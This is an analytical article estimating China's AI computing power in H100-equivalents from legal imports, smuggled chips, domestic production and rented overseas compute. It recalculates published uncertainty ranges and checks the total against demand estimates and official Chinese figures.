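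Exporters also need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data center's customer is, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. This should make it harder to hide a Chinese customer behind a local company, because American officials can examine the buyer before the chips arrive, but it does not affect chips already in those countries.

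Two gaps could keep some rentals outside the rule. The first is an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products to show a user. ByteDance's main business depends on such systems, and an outsider might struggle to tell what a cluster is running. The second is that the rule depends on what the exporter knows, and intermediaries like Speedmatrix can hide the final user.

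### Early effects

Chinese companies rushed to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad in early November to get ahead of the rule they expected, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI, one of China's leading model developers, approached smaller cloud companies in Europe. A White House adviser had said that summer that Moonshot was using high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. If many of these reservations succeeded, rented compute may have peaked just before the rule took effect, at a level above the estimates from April and May.

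Nvidia had also begun to limit these rentals. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia told its cloud partners to find at least 51% of their customers outside China. The quota would be pointless unless Chinese customers made up more than half of some partners' business.

Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the company expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. If each release needs the same amount of compute and nothing else causes delays, a doubling of the interval would mean that Moonshot gets about half its compute from abroad. The sources were anonymous, and a company facing new restrictions may have reasons to exaggerate or play down the damage, but their account is one of the few public clues to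 how much a Chinese developer depends on rented chips.

The evidence is less clear for another developer, Z.AI, which had planned to release its next flagship model in November. The rule could push the launch into 2027. But the model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at stopping Z.AI from training on their models' answers, so attributing the whole delay to chips would overstate the rule's effect.

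The change has affected data center operators too. The cost of renting a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. The head of Liquid Compute, which publishes the price index, said that Asian operators are trying to find American customers for their capacity (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*). The price drop suggests that demand has weakened but not collapsed. Operators with Chinese tenants may also be waiting for their licence decisions before looking for replacements.

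Malaysia has the most to lose. It attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centers and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that projects counting on Chinese demand are now at risk. The government is advising operators not to serve seven firms on the US blacklist, including Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026).

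### Does rented compute belong in the pool?

An estimate that leaves out compute rented abroad would miss the hardware behind some of China's best models. The Carnegie Endowment finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. It considers cloud compute more than sufficient for training frontier models and analysing intelligence, though autonomous weapons and some battlefield decisions still require chips on site. At least 11 Chinese entities with links to the state have also sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries.

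Latency, the delay in sending data over long distances, probably does not prevent Chinese users from training large models on chips rented abroad. The chips exchange results inside the data center, so only the training data has to cross the border, and it can be sent beforehand. A text collection of 30 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, is 120 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second could transfer in a little over a day. ChinaTalk cites latency as a reason to doubt that such training is possible, but a reader disagreed in the comments and thought China's own limits on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

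The main argument against counting rented compute is that the user can lose it. Washington can now pressure a provider to end a contract, and a state could not rely on foreign chips in a conflict. Even in ordinary times, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud*, renters can face limited allocations, queues and less freedom to customise the system, although training should go fairly smoothly for a company that can rent enough.

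Cutting off access prevents a training run only if it happens early, however, because the customer can copy the finished model home. A cluster the size of Aolani's, running at 40% of its peak speed, would perform about 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. That is slightly more than training Grok 4 required, so a company that already had such a cluster when the rule took effect could complete a run of that size before the deadline for a licence. Losing access would disrupt inference more, since a service that answers users' questions needs chips every day.

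Renting also makes secrecy harder. Heim and Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, point out that cloud providers can monitor and control how much compute each customer uses, because they already measure it for billing. A state that wanted to train a military model in secret would leave records with a foreign company and have to put its data and model on that company's machines. But those records help a rival government only if it can see them. Amazon could have known how many chips Shenzhen University was using, but the US government had no routine way to find out. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed customer checks to close this gap.

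The objections are strongest for a secret state project that begins after February 2027, and weakest for commercial training before then. Until November 2026, rented compute fitted the definition of the ungoverned pool because US rules generally provided no way to see or limit its use. Whether it still fits depends on licences. If BIS grants them with reporting conditions, Chinese companies could keep using the same chips through a governed channel. If it refuses and the providers comply, that compute will no longer be available to China. Only rentals that are too small for the rule, exempt from it or hidden from BIS would remain ungoverned, and nobody has published an estimate of how large they are.

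## Adding the four channels into one total

ChinaTalk puts the computing power available to China in early 2026 at 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.8 to 4.8 million. All three numbers come from adding up the columns of this table:

| Channel | Lower limit (H100e) | Median (H100e) | Upper limit (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign chips | 395,000 | 460,000 | 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 193,500 | 452,000 | 1,345,000 |
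| Chips made in China | 560,000 | 904,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Rented compute | 600,000 | 1,026,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Sum | 1,748,500 | 2,842,000 | 4,815,000 |

Adding the limits this way makes the interval too wide unless the errors in all four channels go in the same direction. The sum can also count some chips twice, and it leaves out nearly everything China acquired in 2026.

### What the added limits assume

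The true amount in each channel has a 5% chance of being below the lower limit. If the four errors are independent, the chance that all four amounts are that low is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 160,000. The total could also fall below 1.75 million in other ways, for instance if smuggling and rentals were extremely low and the other two only fairly low, but the overall chance would still be far less than the 5% that a 90% interval should leave on each side.

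Adding the channels' limits would be right only if the channels were perfectly correlated, and ChinaTalk doesn't argue that they are. The same condition applies to adding the limits for ChinaTalk's two years of smuggling.

### The range with independent errors

There is a quick way to combine errors that are independent. Take the distance from each median to its upper limit, which in thousands of H100e is 110 for legal chips, 893 for smuggled chips, 196 for domestic chips and 774 for rentals. Then square the distances, add the squares and take the square root:

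√(110² + 893² + 196² + 774²) ≈ 1,200

The upper limit for the total is therefore about 1.2 million above the median, not 2.0 million, which puts it at 4.0 million. The distances to the lower limits (65,000, 259,000, 344,000 and 426,000) combine to about 610,000, which gives a lower limit of 2.2 million.

This shortcut is exact only for errors that follow a symmetrical bell curve, and most of these don't. Smuggling, for example, could exceed its median by 893,000 H100e but can't fall short of it by more than 452,000. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, suits such lopsided ranges better. Its spread, σ, comes from the two limits:

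σ = ln(upper limit ÷ lower limit) ÷ 3.29

The 3.29 is the width of the middle 90% of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. The median is the square root of the product of the two limits, and the average is the median times e^(σ²/2).

| Channel | σ | Fitted median (H100e) | Average (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign chips | 0.11 | 474,000 | 477,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.59 | 510,000 | 607,000 |
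| Chips made in China | 0.21 | 785,000 | 802,000 |
| Rented compute | 0.33 | 1,039,000 | 1,099,000 |

The averages add up to about 3.0 million H100e. If the channels are independent, the total has a median of about 2.9 million and a 90% interval of roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million, the same as the shortcut gave. These figures are recalculated from ChinaTalk's published ranges and are not ChinaTalk's own. The new interval is 1.8 million wide, and the original was 3.1 million wide.

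The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, whether or not the errors are linked, so the 3.0 million average doesn't depend on assuming independence. The median of the total, however, is slightly higher than the sum of the four medians, because the smuggled amount has a small chance of being extremely high.

The lognormal fits domestic production poorly because ChinaTalk's interval extends further below its median than above it. The fitted median is 785,000 H100e, below ChinaTalk's 904,000. Using ChinaTalk's medians with the same spreads would raise the lower limit of the total to about 2.3 million and leave the upper limit at 4.0 million.

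### Which errors are linked

Full independence isn't realistic either. Smuggling and rentals account for about nine-tenths of the variance in the total, and the estimates for both start from reported cases and scale up to cover unreported ones. If reporters and investigators find a smaller share of Chinese deals than estimators assume, both estimates will be too low.

Errors in chip ratings also push the smuggled and rented estimates in the same direction. Much of the computing power in both channels comes from Blackwell chips, so counting a B200 as 2.5 H100e when it should be 2.3 makes both estimates too high. The error is at most about 8%, which is small compared with the uncertainty about how many chips there are.

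Enforcement could link smuggling and rentals in the opposite direction. A company that can't get smuggled chips may rent instead, so an estimator who underrates how well border checks work will put smuggling too high and rentals too low. Companies may also switch from renting to buying smuggled chips. When Nvidia limited Chinese customers' rentals in late 2026, the black-market price of a rack of B300s rose to $2.8 million, according to Downing. Renters switching to smuggled chips may have contributed to the rise, though a shortage of those chips would also have raised the price.

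Measures closer to the factory reduce both smuggling and rental, because a server that never reaches Malaysia can't be smuggled into China or rented to a Chinese company. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Supermicro have told customers there that they can't ship servers already on order (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, *No Red Flags*, 2026).

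Legal sales and smuggling may also partly offset each other. For example, Chinese buyers looked for substitutes when the H20 was banned. But legal sales are known so well that this offset hardly affects the width of the interval.

No one has measured how strong these links are, but their possible effect can be calculated. A correlation of +0.3 between the errors in smuggling and rentals would widen the interval for the total by about 13%, to roughly 2.1 to 4.2 million H100e. A correlation of −0.3 would narrow it by about 15%. Even if the errors in all four channels had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the interval would be about 2.0 to 4.5 million, still narrower than ChinaTalk's. A slightly positive correlation between smuggling and rentals seems most likely, because the undetected share directly affects both estimates, while enforcement could make the correlation either positive or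 negative.

### Chips that could be counted twice

The same chip can be counted in two channels. If an estimator listed all 136,000 of Megaspeed's chips as rented, then added the 50,000 missing from Nvidia's first audit to the smuggling total, they would count those 50,000 chips, or about 111,000 H100e, twice.

Sorting chips by location prevents double counting, because no chip is both in China and abroad. If all the missing chips were in Malaysian warehouses, any that Chinese customers used would be counted abroad instead of in China. The total would still change, because removing a known case from Epoch AI's estimate also lowers the estimated number of undetected chips.

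Chinese companies can also rent servers inside China. Grunewald describes Chinese financing records in which Moonshot AI rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the records. If they are accurate, the servers should be counted as owned stock, since no foreign government can switch them off. A researcher who collected Moonshot's rental contracts without checking where the servers were located would probably add them to rented compute, even though Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is already meant to cover them.

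Within the smuggling estimate, the evidence on diversion also overlaps with the evidence on resale. Five cases, totaling about 9,200 H100e, appear in both of Epoch AI's lists. The $1 billion of sales that the Financial Times reported for mid-2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100e, could contain a much larger overlap. The newspaper repeatedly mentioned Supermicro servers, but Epoch AI couldn't tell how many came from the scheme in the Supermicro indictment. Epoch AI avoids double counting by averaging its diversion and resale estimates. Adding them would give 1.23 million H100e, nearly twice its combined median of 660,000.

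Trade statistics are a third source of evidence on the same shipments. Juniewicz found a $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records. An estimator can use this to adjust the estimate for the smuggling channel but shouldn't add the gap to it.

Counting parts as well as finished chips would count some domestic production twice. The Ascend dies that TSMC made and the 13 million stacks of HBM that China stockpiled add computing power only when they are built into chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the foreign HBM in 2026, so by the end of that year the count of Ascends should already include nearly all of it.

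Smuggled HBM accounts for about 230,000 of the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, either directly or by making the older HBM stockpile last longer. Those chips, equal to about 160,000 H100e, belong under domestic production because the smuggling line covers only finished foreign chips.

The same chip can appear in a purchase order, an export licence and a delivery, so it would be wrong to add any two of these figures: the 880,000 licensed chips, the 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong, and the H200s that have entered the mainland, which Grunewald puts at only about 40,000. Chinese companies may also install some of their licensed H200s in data centers outside the mainland. An estimator who counts overseas clusters separately would have to exclude those chips from legal imports.

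Company accounts also make it hard to distinguish chips that have been sold from chips that are running. Epoch AI's ownership figures exclude Nvidia's own inventory, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, but don't account for the time servers spend with assemblers or distributors. They also count every H20 as Chinese-owned, although Nvidia sold about $500 million worth to a customer outside China in the last quarter of H20 sales. At roughly $12,000 a chip, that is 42,000 chips, or only about 6,000 H100e.

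### The same data behind different estimates

Epoch AI finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled or rented chips. ChinaTalk's figures for Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips, which it took from Epoch AI, add up to 1.16 million H100e, or 5.8% of a world total of 20 million. Because the two estimates share a source, their agreement doesn't confirm either one. If Epoch AI had overestimated Huawei's output by a fifth, both estimates would be too high by well over 100,000 H100e and would still agree.

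Comparisons with the United States can count chips twice in another way. ChinaTalk says China has access to more than an eighth of the world's AI computing power but rents over a third of it. Epoch AI's world total lists rented chips under their owners, so the cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor counts as Oracle's. Anyone who counts it as China's also has to subtract it from the American total.

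### A ledger for the end of 2026

Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with Epoch AI's newer one raises its total from 2.84 million to 3.05 million H100e. Including what China acquired in 2026 adds about 1.54 million more. The updated total is again a recalculation that no organization has published in this form, and several of its ranges are judgements.

| Line | H100e | Range | Period covered | Source |
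|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign chips before the H200 | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | To April 2025 | ChinaTalk |
| H200s delivered to the mainland | 40,000 | 30,000–130,000 | December 2025 to November 2026 | Grunewald; range from press reports and Nvidia's revenue |
| Chips smuggled by the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | To December 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Chips smuggled in 2026 | 400,000 | 150,000–1 million | Calendar year 2026 | Judgement from the evidence below |
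| Chinese chips made by the end of 2025 | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | To December 2025, some makers only to June | ChinaTalk |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 | 600,000–1.3 million | Forecast of September 2026 | Epoch AI; range is a judgement |
| Other Chinese makers' output in 2026 | 220,000 | 100,000–400,000 | Calendar year 2026 | Derived from Epoch AI's 80% share for Huawei; range is a judgement |
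| Owned stock | 3.6 million | 2.6–5.3 million | End of 2026 | Sum of the lines above |
| Rented compute | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.8 million | Early 2026, assumed unchanged | ChinaTalk |
| Both together | 4.6 million | 3.5–6.5 million | End of 2026 | Sum |

The ranges for the sums assume that errors in lines of the same kind go in the same direction. If investigators missed more smuggling in 2025 than Epoch AI assumes, they probably missed more in 2026 too, and a wrong rating for Huawei's chips would affect both years' output. The calculation therefore adds the distances from the median to the limits within legal purchases, within smuggling and within domestic production, then uses the square-root method to combine those three groups and rentals. The distances above the median are 200,000 H100e for legal purchases, 1,540,000 for smuggling, 796,000 for domestic production and 774,000 for rentals,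 which combine to about 1.9 million.

The number of chips smuggled in 2026 is the least certain figure in the total, because there is no published estimate. One clue is an October forecast by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026) reports that IFP expected China to have 4.6 million H100e by the end of 2026, about 22% of it from smuggled chips. That is about 1 million H100e, or 350,000 more than Epoch AI's total for the end of 2025.

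Nanos and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, point to a larger flow. They say that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Epoch AI allowed 1,472 watts of equipment power for each H100 and 2,080 for each B200 when it estimated an American cloud company's fleet. At those rates, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1 million H100s or 720,000 B200s, or 1 to 1.7 million H100e. Subtracting Epoch AI's 660,000 leaves roughly 350,000 to 1 million H100e for 2026, if the 1.5 gigawatts also refer to equipment power and nearly all the chips were smuggled.

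Nanos and colleagues also find at least $11 billion in suspicious trade in public statistics for 2026. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it shipped the server. A Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures.

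Prices suggest that such a gap does not consist only of ordinary servers, which China may import freely. Nanos and colleagues calculate average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit for the Malaysian and Indonesian trade, far more than an ordinary server costs. At $400,000 each, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers. With eight B200s in each, they would hold 220,000 chips, or about 500,000 H100e. This is probably too high an estimate for smuggling alone, because the statistics include some ordinary servers and only some of the shipments were direct imports into China.

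Epoch AI gave reasons in April to expect less smuggling, including the disruption of several large operations. A central figure of 400,000 H100e, somewhat below Epoch AI's 480,000 for 2025, allows for the evidence on both sides. Omitting this figure would lower the total to 4.2 million, but it would mean assuming that smuggling stopped on 1 January 2026.

For Huawei, the lower limit of 600,000 H100e is slightly below what it would make if every Ascend 950DT were delayed until 2027. The upper limit of 1.3 million is based on Epoch AI's statement that Huawei's output would be at most 6% of Nvidia's, even at the extremes of Epoch's intervals. Six percent of Nvidia's expected 23 million H100e is 1.4 million, but that figure combines high output at Huawei with average output at Nvidia, so a slightly lower limit is reasonable.

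The figure for legal imports of H200s could be somewhat low. In August, the market research firm TrendForce still considered shipments into China highly uncertain. *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), also from TrendForce, predicted that Chinese products would take nearly 90% of the country's high-end AI chip market that year. If that share refers to computing power, domestic output of 1.1 million H100e would leave room for about 130,000 H100e of imports, which is the top of the range in the ledger. The comparison doesn't hold if the share refers to revenue or the number of chips.

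Rented compute stays at ChinaTalk's figure. This is well above King's lower bound, but it matches IFP's forecast of about 1 million H100e for the end of 2026, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). IFP made that forecast before the American licensing rule. Even so, rentals may not have fallen much by the end of December, given the November rush to reserve capacity and the licence deadline still ahead.

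IFP's total of 4.6 million H100e matches the ledger's, and the parts are close. IFP's percentages imply about 1.1 million for rentals, 1.0 million for smuggling and 2.5 million for everything else, while the ledger has 1.0, 1.1 and 2.5 million. But the match is weak support for the ledger's total, because the ledger's smuggling figure for 2026 rests partly on IFP's forecast, and IFP covers the same four channels, probably with some of the same data from Epoch AI.

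### What the ledger leaves out

Some chips in the ledger will not be working on 31 December. About 1.54 million H100e of owned stock arrives during 2026. If chips arrive evenly through the year and take three months to enter service, a quarter of that stock, or 385,000 H100e, will still be in transit or waiting for installation. Counting only working chips, owned stock would then be about 3.2 million H100e.

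The ledger doesn't subtract worn-out chips either. The oldest chips that Chinese companies bought legally, the A100s and A800s, amount to 100,000 H100e, so the total would drop by only about 2% even if all of them had failed. Failures among smuggled chips could matter more, because Nvidia doesn't service them. ChinaTalk says it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them.

Correcting for these two omissions would lower the total. But the ledger also excludes the H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong, which would raise owned stock by about a sixth if Beijing let them all in.

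Nearly all the owned stock is ungoverned. The exception is the H200s, which American officials licensed under conditions, but they amount to only 40,000 H100e, too little to change a rounded total. If licensed rentals count as governed, the ungoverned total is the 3.6 million H100e of owned stock plus only the rentals that escape the November 2026 rule.

### How to report the result

ChinaTalk is confident that its estimate is right to within an order of magnitude, but says it "would be shocked if it were accurate far beyond that". Some of the estimate's inputs look much more exact. For example, it lists 197,789 A100s, although Epoch AI thinks China's share of A100 sales could be from 10% to 20%.

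Rounding can also mislead. ChinaTalk's companion article on China's demand for compute gives the supply estimate as about 2.7 million H100e, and ChinaTalk's later *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* reports that the two methods agreed on roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million. A reader could easily mistake that range for the margin of error, but it is 0.3 million wide, a tenth of the width of the 90% interval in the original article.

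Two significant digits are enough for this total, as long as estimators round only at the end. For the end of 2026, a fair estimate is that China has about 3.6 million H100e of chips (2.6 to 5.3 million) and can use about 1.0 million more (0.6 to 1.8 million) in data centers abroad.

The two separate subtotals are more useful than the single figure of 4.6 million because readers can see how much compute would remain if Chinese companies lost access to foreign data centers.

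A published total should also come with the assumptions that could change it noticeably. The date matters most here because the stock grew by about half in 2026. The others are the use of peak 8-bit speed, the treatment of chips that are not yet installed, and whether the range assumes that errors are independent. Adding the low limits together and the high limits together would widen the ledger's range from 3.5–6.5 million H100e to 2.7–7.9 million, using the same estimates.

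Better data on smuggling would narrow the range more than any other improvement. If the number of smuggled chips were known exactly and matched the ledger, the range for the total would be 3.7 to 5.7 million H100e, about a third narrower than it is now. Exact figures for rentals would narrow it only to about 3.6 to 6.3 million.

The most useful number to have would be the share of smuggling that is detected, which estimators now borrow from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Inspectors could measure something closer to it by choosing overseas data centers at random, counting the chips and comparing the counts with delivery records. They would then know how often chips go missing at sites nobody had suspected. The United States may soon have the staff for such checks. 정 reports that the country is increasing its export control officers abroad from eight in 2025 to 20 by the end of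 2026, and plans to have 65 a year later if Congress approves the money.

Data on rentals would help less but should be easier to get, because providers with large Chinese customers now need licences. If BIS publishes even the combined size of their applications, estimators could replace much of the guesswork in the rental estimate with a count.

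## Testing the total against demand, official figures and sales records

A useful check on this sum of uncertain estimates needs evidence other than chip counts, such as the work the chips do, the capacity that data centers report to Beijing or the electricity they draw. If ChinaTalk overlooked a channel, or the press exaggerated the cluster in Johor, adding the estimates up more carefully would not reveal the mistake, and a second count of chips from the same sources would probably repeat it.

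### Working back from demand

ChinaTalk published a check of this kind the day after its supply count. It estimated how much AI work China does and how many chips that work requires. The two analysts did not compare numbers until both had finished, and both arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. ChinaTalk took the match as a sign that it "may be on the right track".

The demand-side calculation has three steps:

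237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000

431,000 + 128,000 ≈ 558,000 (before rounding of the inputs)

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The 237,000 H100e is the inference load, expressed as chips running around the clock. Business software that calls AI models makes up the largest part, about 50,000. ChinaTalk based that estimate on OpenAI's statement that around 200 organizations each used more than 1 trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. If each used only the minimum, the total would be 290 trillion tokens a year, enough to keep 41,000 H100e busy at 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour. ChinaTalk then added guesses for other American providers and put Chinese demand at 40% of the American total. Surveillance, military and industrial uses account for another 45,000, the estimate ChinaTalk trusts least.

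Chips that serve users are partly idle at night and between requests. ChinaTalk assumes they are busy 55% of the time, so a workload that would keep 237,000 chips fully busy requires 431,000 installed chips.

The training estimate starts from the 2.788 million H800-hours that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. ChinaTalk raises this by half to allow for suspected underreporting, then estimates how many runs, failed experiments and smaller projects other Chinese organizations carry out. The total is 298 million H100e-hours a year, or about 71 times the adjusted V3 run. If training clusters run four months a year at 80% utilisation, each chip provides 2,336 hours, so the work requires 128,000 chips.

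The last step divides by "whole-fleet utilisation", the share of all the chips China has ever bought that are in use at a given moment. ChinaTalk's central value is 20%. The estimate is 1.9 million H100e at 30% utilisation and 5.6 million at 10%.

### Idle chips counted twice

The total of 558,000 H100e already includes idle chips. Of the 431,000 for inference, 194,000 are idle at any moment, and the training clusters are idle for two-thirds of the year. Dividing that total by 20% counts the idle chips twice, since ChinaTalk gives training hardware sitting idle between runs as one reason for choosing such a low percentage.

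To use the 20% consistently, an estimator should divide only the average running load. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, the training work keeps about 34,000 H100e busy:

(237,000 + 34,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 1.4 million

This correction is not ChinaTalk's own, but it uses only ChinaTalk's inputs. The range becomes 0.9 to 2.7 million H100e, so even its upper end is slightly below the original central estimate. A total of 2.8 million would mean just under 10% of China's chips were busy on average.

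ChinaTalk could avoid the double counting by redefining the 20% as the share of chips that have entered regular service, but that would imply 2.2 million H100e were in transit, starting up or in reserve. Delivery delays can't explain that many, because China's owned stock grew by a little over 1 million H100e in all of 2025 and Epoch AI assumes Nvidia's chips enter service within half a year of sale.

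### The running load is probably too low

The corrected figure of 1.4 million is not a better estimate of the pool, because ChinaTalk's estimate of the work looks too small. ChinaTalk includes 1.03 million H100e of rented compute in its supply count. If those chips were busy 55% of the time, they alone would do the work of 564,000 H100e, twice ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China. Companies would be unlikely to pay for so much capacity abroad if half of it could do all their work.

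Token counts also suggest a heavier load. Chinese officials put daily use at 100 trillion tokens at the end of 2025 and 140 trillion by March 2026, according to the Fujian Provincial Government (2026). *2025年我国数据生产总量占全球超27%* (Liu, 2026) reports about 21,100 trillion tokens for all of 2025. At ChinaTalk's own conversion rate, its 50,000 H100e for business use would process only about 350 trillion tokens a year.

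Converting tokens into chips is very uncertain, however. At 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, 140 trillion tokens a day would need 7.3 million H100e, far more than China has by any estimate. For casual users, ChinaTalk assumes about 1,000 H100e can serve 300 million people using 1,000 tokens a day each, or 12.5 million tokens per H100e-hour. At that rate, the same daily total would need about 470,000 H100e.

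Both rates are possible, because a large model writing a long answer needs far more computation per token than a small model reading a prompt. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* gives unknown model sizes and rising efficiency as reasons why token totals are hard to interpret. Still, even 470,000 is twice ChinaTalk's inference load, and that figure excludes work that produces no tokens, such as most video surveillance.

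Some evidence supports low utilisation. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus Explained* describes excess capacity left by companies that had stopped training new models, though ChinaTalk expected the surplus to end in mid-2025. In November 2025 a government research institute still found large differences in how heavily AI data centers were used, especially those that local governments had funded (CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）* (2025)). Chips can sit idle in a provincial data center while ByteDance is short of them, particularly if the idle ones are slow or hard to program.

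Utilisation can't have stayed constant while token use grew roughly a hundredfold in 2025. ChinaTalk's scenarios for the end of 2026 nonetheless hold it at 20%, so a fivefold rise in inference implies a fleet of 11 million H100 equivalents, more than twice the 4.6 million that the supply evidence suggests. Companies would put idle chips to work before buying that many new ones.

The agreement between ChinaTalk's two estimates is therefore very weak evidence that either is right. Even with the double counting, any utilisation from 12% to 31% would have produced a total inside the supply count's 90% interval. That is nearly the whole range ChinaTalk considered plausible, so the test was very unlikely to fail, and the close match between the central figures is mostly luck. ChinaTalk acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out. The demand estimate is more useful as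 a rough minimum, because China could not do this much AI work with much less than half a million H100e.

### The Chinese government's figure

According to an official speech, China had 1,590,000 petaFLOPS of AI computing power at the end of 2025 (one petaFLOPS is 10^15 operations a second). The National Data Administration, which oversees China's data policy, repeated the figure in a June 2026 report, and the news site Huanqiu gives its precision as FP16, or 16 bits.

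The H100's 16-bit speed is about 989 trillion operations a second, half its 8-bit speed. The conversion is therefore:

1.59 × 10^21 ÷ 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 1.6 million H100e

Someone who overlooked the precision and divided by the 8-bit speed would get 0.8 million. The lower figure could also be right if data centers reported the doubled speeds that Nvidia advertises for calculations that skip zeros. The official total doesn't include a list of chips, so outsiders can't rule this out.

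The official figure covers data centers in China, so it should be compared with owned stock, excluding rentals. ChinaTalk's counts of legal and domestic chips, plus Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips, add up to 2.0 million H100e at the end of 2025. If chips take three months to enter service, roughly 1.75 million H100e were running at that point, about 9% more than the official figure.

The test can be repeated with Beijing's other announcements. Figures from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology appear in Gu (2025), *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*, Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) and a report by Xinhua (2026). Internet Info Agency (2026) carries a figure from the National Institute of Data Development. One EFLOPS is 1,000 petaFLOPS.

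| Date | Chinese body | EFLOPS | H100e at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Industry ministry | 788 | 0.80 million |
| December 2025 | National Data Administration | 1,590 | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | Industry ministry | 1,882 | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | Industry ministry | 2,185 | 2.21 million |
| June 2026 | National Institute of Data Development | 2,400 | 2.43 million |

The supply estimate for June 2026 is about 2.4 million H100e in service, after adding half of the 1.54 million expected for 2026 and again leaving out three months of deliveries. The two official figures for that month are 2.2 and 2.4 million. Without smuggled chips, the supply estimate would be about 1.65 million. The official figures therefore probably include either many smuggled chips or processors that ChinaTalk leaves out, such as gaming cards.

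Older official figures can't be used to extend the comparison. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) reports 90 EFLOPS of AI computing power at the end of 2024, out of a national total of 280. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) gives that total at 32-bit precision, at which AI chips are much slower. If the 90 EFLOPS were measured at 16-bit precision, it would equal 91,000 H100e, but Chinese companies had bought 116,000 H800s alone by late 2023. Most of the apparent jump to 788 EFLOPS six months later must therefore come from the change in precision.

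Gu reports that in February 2025 the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur forecast that China would reach 1,037 EFLOPS that year. That is about a third less than Beijing later announced, but the forecast came before most of that year's smuggling and Huawei's production.

The official numbers also have weaknesses. Two bodies' figures for the same month differ by 10%. Local officials may want to report impressive capacity, and ChinaTalk's article on the chip surplus describes "fake" clusters that supposedly had 10,000 chips. But operators with smuggled chips may prefer not to report them.

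Even so, the official figure is a better test than the demand estimate, because it could easily have contradicted the supply count. If smuggling had reached the top of Epoch AI's range, 1.6 million H100e, China would have owned about 3 million by the end of 2025, nearly twice the official figure. The official data make a total that high less likely, but they can't rule out a large hidden stock or be used to check rented compute.

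### China's share of world sales

Epoch AI puts China's share of the world's AI compute at just over 5%, while ChinaTalk puts it at more than an eighth. Epoch AI's estimate is lower mostly because it leaves out smuggled chips, rented compute and every Chinese chipmaker except Huawei.

| What counts as China's | Total (H100e) | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal Nvidia and AMD chips, and Huawei's | 1.16 million | 5.8% |
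| Adding other Chinese makers | 1.36 million | 6.8% |
| Adding smuggled chips | 2.02 million | 10% |
| Adding rented compute | 3.05 million | 15% |

The rows use ChinaTalk's counts, with Epoch AI's figure for smuggling. On the same scale, the official Chinese total is about 8%. The third row is consistent with Epoch AI's smuggling report, according to which 660,000 H100e would be roughly a third of China's total compute, though ChinaTalk and Epoch AI share most of their data.

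A percentage also depends on the world total, which has changed. Epoch AI reported more than 15 million H100e in January 2026 and about 20 million in April. Applying the 5% to the January figure would give 750,000 H100e for China instead of 1 million. In mid-April, Epoch AI (2026) also removed around 1 million H100e from its ownership data because it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. That correction raised China's percentage slightly but left its number of chips unchanged.

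### Electricity and satellite images

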